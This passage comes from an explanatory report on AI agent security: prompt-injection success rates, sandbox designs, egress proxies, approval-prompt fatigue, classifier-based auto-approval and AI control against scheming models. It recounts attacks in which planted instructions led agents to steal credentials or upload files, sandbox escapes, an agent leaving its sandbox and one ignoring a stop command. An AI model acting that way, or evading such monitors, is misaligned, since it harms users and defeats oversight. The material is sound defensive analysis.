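| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

Only the last two rows clearly come from the same test, so the fall from 63% to 5–6% may overstate the progress. Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. At 4.7% per attempt on Opus 4.5, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The actual figure is 63%, which suggests that some targets resist almost every attack.

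Attack success rates also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, and that the model did much worse in a browser. Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested. A review on LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to planted instructions has since improved again, but that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation it can't verify.

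*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an independent public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks continued at a steady rate, so the participants were not running out of ideas. However, they had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the agent's conversation before writing their text.

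The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is about a ninth of its rate in Gray Swan's benchmark, which shows how much the result depends on the attacks used. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite attacks after learning which ones worked. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a small model let 28% of the rewritten attacks through. Of five defences that had stopped almost all the fixed attacks on that model, only Progent remained effective. Attacks succeeded most often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. CaMeL also has trouble with these requests.

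For the strongest models, then, CaMeL's guarantee is a better reason to use it than measured attack rates. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without help, so CaMeL could not improve its score, but the test used fixed attacks and a determined attacker would adapt. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A company might reasonably rely on training for an agent that summarises news, but use CaMeL for one that makes payments, despite its lower completion rate.

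### When the user passes on the attack

Both approaches assume that the user's own request is safe. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested that assumption by sending a colleague a seemingly ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with instructions to read secret credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

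Anthropic's model defences check for actions that the user did not ask for, but here the user had asked for everything the agent did. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. CaMeL's fixed plan would not have helped either, because the privileged model would have included the theft in the program. A data policy might still have blocked the transfer if someone had thought to restrict where credentials could go.

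Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence in this case was to restrict the agent's environment by keeping the credentials out of its reach and blocking the connection to the outside address. After the exercise, the researchers posted the prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

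## How do sandboxes contain the agents people use?

Keeping the credentials out of reach would have stopped the theft in Anthropic's exercise because such a limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When a model tries to open a file, the surrounding software starts a process (a running program). The process sends a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the sandbox's rules forbid access to the file, the call fails, whether the model was tricked, made a mistake or meant to do harm.

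Sandboxes also limit the damage from accidents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the system the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to run agents during training, describes an agent that used an ordinary search command to look for some text in every file on a machine. One of the files gave access to the kernel's internal records, and reading it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. A crash like this stops every agent that shares the kernel.

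### Three strengths of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host, the machine they run on, the agent's code can touch.

An operating-system sandbox is the lightest kind. The agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host, and the kernel filters what they can reach. macOS includes a filter called Seatbelt, and a tool called bubblewrap does a similar job on Linux. Typical rules let a process write only inside the project folder and send its network traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards messages only to approved addresses. In its deployment guide, Anthropic rates the loss of speed as very low. But the process shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug might let it escape. The rules must also allow every system call the agent's tools need, and each of those calls might reach such a bug.

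A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. In an ordinary container, the program's system calls still go to the host's kernel, but gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a substitute kernel in between. When a process requests its own ID number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table without contacting the host's kernel. When gVisor needs the host, it makes its own call from a short list and never forwards the original. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

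According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, pure calculation runs at full speed, but system calls take longer and each sandbox needs extra memory. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, puts the delay at 2–5 milliseconds for each new network connection. Users would hardly notice this delay, because the model takes 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. File reads are 20–40% slower, which matters more to a programmer whose tools read thousands of files. Some programs also fail because they need a kernel feature that gVisor lacks. gVisor doesn't protect the files and connections that the container is allowed to use, and it doesn't stop side-channel attacks on the processor, which resemble Lampson's covert channels.

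A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host, so a bug in that kernel does not by itself endanger the host. The host must set aside memory for the virtual machine and needs time to start the second kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud, reduces both by leaving out most of the simulated hardware. It can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. Code in the virtual machine can still reach the hypervisor, the remaining simulated devices and any folders the host shares.

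A virtual machine is therefore not always the safer choice. gVisor's *Security Model* compares assuming that it is to assuming a car is safe because of how its body is built. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on Macs, considers virtual machines stronger than containers but leaves open how they compare with Seatbelt. Which is safer depends on the attacks the user expects.

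Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted the security flaws published in the main components between May 2024 and May 2026.

| Component | Type | Published flaws | Flaws that might allow an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Ordinary container | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Container with a substitute kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Virtual machine | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Virtual machine | 2 | 1 |

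The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. Code in an ordinary container can try to exploit any of them that an unprivileged program can reach. Code in a virtual machine can normally attack only the virtual machine's own kernel, and gVisor blocks most routes to the host's kernel. Whether the agent shares the host's kernel therefore matters more than the small differences in the table. The counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. A fifth component, libkrun, had no published flaws, but its developers do no automated testing with random inputs, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to rank it.

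### One design for each product

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products to a different degree, because their users have different needs and skills.

Claude runs code for users of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The container's files last only for the session, and no code runs on the user's computer. Before launch, Anthropic's engineers therefore spent most of their effort protecting the company's own systems and isolating customers from one another. This setup limits the damage Claude can do, but it also limits the tasks Claude can take on, because it can't work directly in the user's folders or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

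Claude Code needs access to the developer's own files and tools. Anthropic first let it read freely but required approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. This was workable for developers, who can usually judge such requests. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox that allows writing inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

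According to Anthropic's current documentation, the built-in sandbox restricts the commands that Claude runs, but Claude Code's own file tools and any connected tool servers run directly on the host. For unattended work without permission prompts, Anthropic tells developers to run Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate version of the sandbox that covers the whole program.

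Cowork is for office workers, many of whom would have to guess if asked to approve a line of code that deletes every temporary file in a folder. An approval from someone who can't evaluate the request adds little protection, so the sandbox itself has to limit what Claude can do. The first version of Cowork ran in a virtual machine with access to the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. Cowork can also open a folder as read-only, or let Claude read and write files but not delete them.

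At first the agent loop, the software that passes requests and results between the model and its tools, also ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside had the authority to grant Claude an exception, so an attacker could not use a planted instruction to get one. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still talk to the user and help fix the problem.

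Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that Claude's code can reach. That is plausible for the code Claude writes, but a flaw in the loop's own software now occurs on the user's computer instead of inside the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some have to communicate with other programs there. It treats them like any other software a user installs, so the virtual machine does not contain them.

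### Codex and AgentCore

OpenAI's Codex uses isolation similar to Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap with a system-call filter on Linux. By default, it can write only in the current workspace and has no network access. The cloud version can use a developer's secrets while it installs software, but the system removes them before the agent starts work.

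Codex normally searches a stored index of the web that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for a stranger to plant instructions, though OpenAI still tells developers to distrust the results. It also prevents searches from leaking data through web addresses, because no outside website receives a request. However, the index may not contain the newest pages.

Companies can use Amazon's AgentCore to run their own agents in the cloud. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer, describes how each session runs in its own isolated environment and can send network traffic only through a gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and checks each call against fixed rules. One rule might allow a customer-service agent to issue refunds only below $500.

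Such a rule lets an engineer calculate the blast radius in advance. If the gateway also limited the agent to 20 refunds a day, the most it could wrongly pay out in a day would be just under $10,000, whatever planted instructions it followed. Without the daily limit, the agent could make thousands of small refunds and the rule would allow each one.

Rules like this are harder to write for Codex. Software can check a refund against a limit because the refund tool has a field for the amount, but a coding agent writes programs, and no single field shows what a program will do. Codex therefore mainly restricts access to files and network addresses, and those restrictions apply to any program.

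### Where may an agent send data?

Egress control limits where data can go from inside a sandbox. Usually, a proxy blocks every internet address that isn't on a list of approved addresses, called an allowlist. OpenAI (2026) uses this method for its own developers. Codex can reach expected addresses, can't reach blocked ones such as a public text-sharing site, and needs approval for any others.

Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without contacting the model. An outside researcher found that an attacker could use this to steal data by planting a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an approved address.

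The proxy worked as designed, but its list approved addresses without limiting what could be done there, so data could leave through an approved service. Lampson's bill leaked data in the same way. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission to use everything the service there can do, including uploading to a stranger's account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the token issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from any other customer's program.

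Common tools don't help much with controlling what an agent does at each address it contacts. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents another sandbox for agents, notes that containers, virtual machines and gVisor have no built-in way to allow some kinds of web request to a site and forbid others. Most web traffic is also encrypted, so a proxy can't check its contents without decrypting it. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, the company's standard proxy relies on the site name that the program provides, and code in the sandbox may be able to disguise the real destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check its contents, but developers then have to set up every tool to trust that proxy.

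Even with a sandbox, Claude's prompts and the files it reads go to Anthropic or another company that runs the model. Customers who don't trust that company with a document have to keep the document away from the agent.

### Keeping credentials outside

Credentials need special care because a thief can keep using them after the session ends. Many agents need to log in to other services, but the password or key can stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds it and forwards the request. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, for example, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside and gives the sandbox a more limited one.

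*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which each job runs in its own virtual machine and the agent receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the credential. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential only in one part of requests to named sites. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, it blocks that traffic. The proxy also removes the real credential from replies, in case a website sends it back.

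An agent that never has a key can't reveal it, but it can still misuse the access the key provides. If the proxy adds a credential that can delete every repository, a hijacked agent can request those deletions, so the credential also needs narrow permissions. Cowork's virtual machine receives a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without cancelling the user's own.

### Trouble outside the sandbox

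A sandbox can't prevent harm that happens before it starts. Claude Code used to read a project's settings when a developer opened the folder, before asking whether the developer trusted it. Those settings could include commands to run at startup, so somebody who downloaded a stranger's project to look at it could run the stranger's commands before answering. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the developer's consent before reading the settings.

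Harm can also happen after the agent has finished. In July 2026, the security firm Pillar Security reported ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* explains that the agents stayed inside their sandboxes and wrote files they had permission to write. Trusted programs outside the sandbox later read those files and acted on them. Three vendors issued patches, while Google lowered the severity of the two reports about its tools.

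These agents could therefore cause damage outside the sandbox, through any program that trusted their files. Vendors had partly anticipated this. OpenAI makes some folders inside the workspace read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and the project's version history, and Anthropic's separate sandbox blocks changes to similar files. But these protections require the vendor to know which files other programs will trust, and a developer may install a new program at any time.

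Strong isolation also makes it harder for the customer's security team to monitor the agent. Many companies install software on staff computers to detect suspicious behaviour, but this software detects Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of Claude's activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as monitoring it live.

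A weaker sandbox would leave more visible to security software, but that software might still not explain much. OpenAI points out that it can report that a file changed or a program started, but not why. OpenAI's security team compares those alerts with Codex's logs, which can show the user's request, the tools Codex used and the actions somebody approved.

### Did the established components hold?

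Anthropic concludes that established components, such as hypervisors and gVisor, held up in all its products, while the software it built around them had flaws. It therefore advises being wary of custom parts. The result is unsurprising, since attackers have tested the established components for much longer.

Two outside records fit this pattern, as both describe weaknesses in Anthropic's own work. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) describes a flaw in the mechanism that limits where Claude Code can send data. NIST's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* records that some versions of Cowork started the virtual machine without checking whether anyone had tampered with its contents.

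A case from July 2026, two months after Anthropic published its account, fits less well. Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could escape its virtual machine and read credentials on a Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The attack combined a flaw in the Linux kernel with a shared connection that exposed the Mac's files far beyond the user's chosen folder. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports that Anthropic partly mitigated the problem. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default.

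Anthropic's conclusion needs a qualification, because Linux is as established as any component in these products. But a flaw in a virtual machine's kernel should endanger only what is inside the virtual machine. Cowork's own set-up shared files so widely that the flaw gave access to the whole computer. Least privilege, in this case a narrower file share, would have limited the damage even after the kernel failed.

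The conclusion also rests on the failures people happened to find. Researchers may look first at new software because they expect it to be weaker, but established components have flaws too, as those published in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor in 2026 show. Outsiders can rarely do this kind of check. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account because sandbox makers seldom document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them.

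### How much supervision can a sandbox replace?

If p is the chance that a task goes badly wrong and B is the blast radius, meaning the most damage in dollars that the agent could do, the expected loss from the task is at most p × B. Supervision reduces p because a person can stop some harmful actions, while a sandbox reduces B by limiting what the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent takes a seriously harmful action in one task out of 10,000. With access to everything on a developer's computer, it could do $200,000 of damage, so the expected loss is up to $20 a task. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions reduces this to $4. If a sandbox instead limits the damage to $5,000, the cost of restoring one project, the expected loss falls to $0.50 without a reviewer. Adding the reviewer would save another $0.40 a task, which is probably less than the reviewer's time costs.

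The comparison holds even if the sandbox sometimes fails. If it failed in 1% of the harmful cases and the agent then did the full $200,000 of damage, the expected loss would be about $0.70 a task, still well below $4. But the failure rate could rise as models improve. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that it has seen Claude leave a sandbox to complete a task.

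A sandbox also doesn't prevent mistakes in the work an agent is allowed to do. An agent with permission to edit a project can introduce a serious error without breaking any rule, and if the company then releases the software, the damage can far exceed $5,000. OpenAI advises developers to keep Codex's changes separate from the main version of a project and to review them as they would a colleague's. Developers who follow this advice can let the agent work without interruption and read its changes afterward.

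## Can a user who approves each action serve as the gatekeeper?

The last example assumed a reviewer who catches 80% of an agent's harmful actions. In practice the reviewer is often the user, who gets a prompt describing the agent's next step and allows or refuses it. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had an easier job because they had a single decision and no other work. A user of a coding agent may answer hundreds of prompts a day while working on a project, nearly all of them about harmless steps in a task the user wants finished. The agent doesn't have to persuade this user, who may approve a harmful request because it looks like the others.

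*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as a manager who has delegated a task and asks whether it is done, not whether it is safe. In the study, 303 people did ordinary tasks with the help of an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. For example, a hidden note in a CV could bias the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed an attack. Technical experts often did worse, which the paper attributes to their trusting the agent's procedure and neglecting its output.

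### What does a 93% approval rate mean?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that a user is inattentive, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might refuse both, along with 68 others that were clumsy ways to do the job, and approve the remaining 93%. A user who refused 70 requests at random would also approve 93%, but would usually approve both harmful ones.

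How people avoid prompts is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Deadlines may matter as much as tiredness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

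*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, approving "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, authorises whatever the script contains.

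Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to answer 100 a day would answer about 16. The 84% figure doesn't measure whether the developer would then catch the harmful ones.

### How many dangerous requests do people catch?

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

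Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts would therefore not be enough to make them good gatekeepers. Real users might be more careful, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

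Other studies found people more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Only 21% of these participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, 35% let it read bank transactions, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some users would welcome the phone call, so not every approval was a mistake.

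*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the approval prompt matters. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and the user can't see the problem from the prompt because it arose several steps earlier.

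Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
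| The same information, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes with the best display and 27 with the simplest, so good prompts are practical only if a company asks few questions.

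The studies also differ in how common bad requests were. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session, while 7 in 18 requests were bad in Yan's study and half were bad in the study by Hossain and colleagues. People who keep seeing bad requests are probably more alert, and a developer's situation at work is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

Studies of earlier security warnings had already found similar problems. As Hossain and colleagues recount, Böhme and Köpsell showed in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues reported that few people noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. But Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. For agents, Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

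*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to present the record of an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, the paper's new interface helped people find errors faster but also increased false confidence.

### Letting a classifier approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, software makes most approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row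 or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, it never receives the AI's arguments. Yampolskiy wanted simple programs to handle contact with a boxed AI for much the same reason.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and missed 17% of the overeager ones. Because there were so few overeager cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

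Suppose an agent issues 5,000 commands, 10 of them overeager. The classifier misses 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 of those and stops 8.3. It also blocks 0.004 × 4,990, or about 20, harmless commands. The share of blocks that are justified is

8.3 / (8.3 + 20) ≈ 0.29,

or roughly 3 in 10. If only one command were overeager, the share would fall to about 4%, although the classifier would be just as accurate. The first stage alone would miss slightly fewer overeager commands but block about 424 harmless ones, which is why Anthropic added the second. A wrong block usually costs only another attempt, whereas a miss could cost a database.

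Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers themselves refused. Combining the two would have added little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

The classifier is weakest when the user's request is vague. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. If a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), for example, it would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the task's scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions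 it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has also given the classifier more information since their April 2026 test, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, these changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

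A user can also ask for a specific action without realizing that it is harmful. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user tells the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrites part of the source code. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The paper's own system first runs a command in a sandbox, then gives an automatic approver a short report of its effects. The report showed that the command had overwritten source code, and the approver blocked it.

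Willison (2026) describes a similar attack, in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch necessary files with a second program that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent evidence and would rather keep dangerous tools and data out of the agent's reach.

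Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which checks only actions that would go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it checked, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If the reviewer refused all the actions that didn't go ahead, it checked about 8% of the total. OpenAI also reports that sessions stop for a person's approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. Like Anthropic's approval rate, these figures measure convenience, not how many harmful actions got through.

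### Asking less often

Approving every action is only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as already under strain, and lists plan reviews and warnings about irreversible actions among the alternatives.

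A user can approve a plan once, before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans over the software's design rather than its safety, but the higher rate suggests that they do read plans. However, a plan can leave out important details. A user who approves "Tidy the project folder" may not learn which files the agent chose to delete until they are gone. A stranger's text may also change what the agent does after approval, unless software holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does.

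Approving a long plan in stages would help with both problems. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people. Confirming at intermediate points reduced the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it to confirming only at the end.

Another option is to ask only before irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, the agent with 5,000 commands would ask about 40 questions, few enough for the user to read a detailed prompt each time. But this approach allows reversible damage, which may spread before anyone notices it. It also requires recognising irreversible actions in advance. Running the deployment tool that overwrote source code would probably not have triggered a question. *Let the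 Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo an action.

The user can instead let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Experienced Claude Code users do this more often. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of oversight.

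But many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. Interrupting an agent can't prevent harm it does before the user notices, and it works only if the user is watching and understands the work, and the agent stops when told. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

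Fixed limits do not depend on anyone's attention, but users seem reluctant to set them. Yan asked one group to decide in advance whether the agent could spend money, send or publish information, delete things, or read private data. For each rule, they could choose always, never or "ask". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions, less than the people who were asked to approve every step.

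An administrator can set the limits instead, which Anthropic recommends when users lack the expertise to judge a request. A rule that no agent may send company files to outside addresses works as well on the five-hundredth request as on the first. But the agent can still do harm within the limits, and the rule will also block some legitimate work. An employee with a good reason to send a file to a new client will have to send it personally or ask the administrator for an exception.

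## What does AI control add to boxing and least privilege?

Approval prompts and fixed limits mostly guard against an agent that makes mistakes or follows a stranger's instructions. AI control research aims to keep the use of AI safe even if the model itself is trying to cause harm. Control researchers share the old worry that an AI might be hostile, but they want to use it for work rather than isolate it.

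AI control is partly an old idea. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom listed checks and balances, in which several systems monitor one another, among the ways to control an oracle. Systematic work on control grew from late 2023, according to Redwood Research's *AI Control Reading List*. Redwood, an AI safety organisation in California, has led much of this work. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and Ryan Greenblatt made the general argument for control in a 2024 Redwood essay, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. AI companies have since adopted the term. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section called "AI Control".

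### The model as a disloyal employee

The essay is about scheming, in which a model deliberately chooses actions that raise its chances of eventually seizing power. A scheming model would hide its aims and sabotage the tests that look for them. Developers have two defences. Alignment, in this argument, means making sure that the model is not scheming. Control means making sure that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it were. A catastrophe requires both defences to fail, so its probability is

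P(scheming) × P(catastrophe | scheming).

If there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and a scheming model would have a 1% chance of defeating the safety measures, the risk is 0.1%. A developer who can't tell whether the chance of scheming is 10% or 50% can still lower the risk by making the safety measures harder to defeat.

Companies that are serious about security already arrange their systems so that a disloyal employee can't do too much damage. They don't try to prove that every employee is loyal, because they would sometimes be wrong. Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, accordingly describes AIs as potential insider threats.

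Least privilege limits the damage a disloyal employee can do, but it still grants the access a task needs, and some tasks need dangerous access. Suppose a company wants an agent to repair the software that records what its agents do. Least privilege lets the agent change that software because the job requires it. A control researcher would ask what a hostile model could do with the same permission. The company might then give the job to a weaker model that it trusts, or have a person review every change.

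Redwood Research treats a model as untrusted once it is capable enough that it might be scheming. In 2024 Shlegeris and Greenblatt were confident that GPT-4 was not scheming, so developers could use it to check stronger models. They said they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly colluding against its developers.

They also count it as a success when developers catch a scheming model in the act before it causes a catastrophe. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 30% chance of being caught, and a 69% chance of failing unnoticed. If the developers ignore what they catch and the model tries 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they stop using the model the first time they catch it, the chance that it ever succeeds is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.30), or about 3%.

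The benefit depends on how developers react to evidence that a model is hostile. Redwood Research argues that clear evidence would make a shutdown far more likely, but a company under commercial pressure might fix the immediate fault and keep running the model.

### Restricting and watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on control. AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* gives two examples of control techniques: restricting what an AI can do and using other models to oversee it.

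An affordance is an action that a system's tools, credentials and surroundings let it take. For example, an agent with a company's payment password can pay a bill even if nobody asked it to. Restricting affordances means taking some of these actions away, which permission scoping and sandboxes both do. Monitoring means that people or software check an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, so that they can raise an alarm or block an action.

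An agent that maintains an online shop's software can't pay anyone from the shop's account if it lacks the payment password, however cleverly it plans and even when nobody is watching. But the agent needs permission to change the shop's code, and that permission allows sabotage as well as repairs. A monitor that reads each change might notice one that sends customers' card numbers to an unknown address.

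Monitoring can also show that something is wrong with the agent. If the agent tries to make a payment and fails because it has no password, the shop's money is safe. But unless somebody sees the failed attempt, the shop will keep trusting the agent with its code. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

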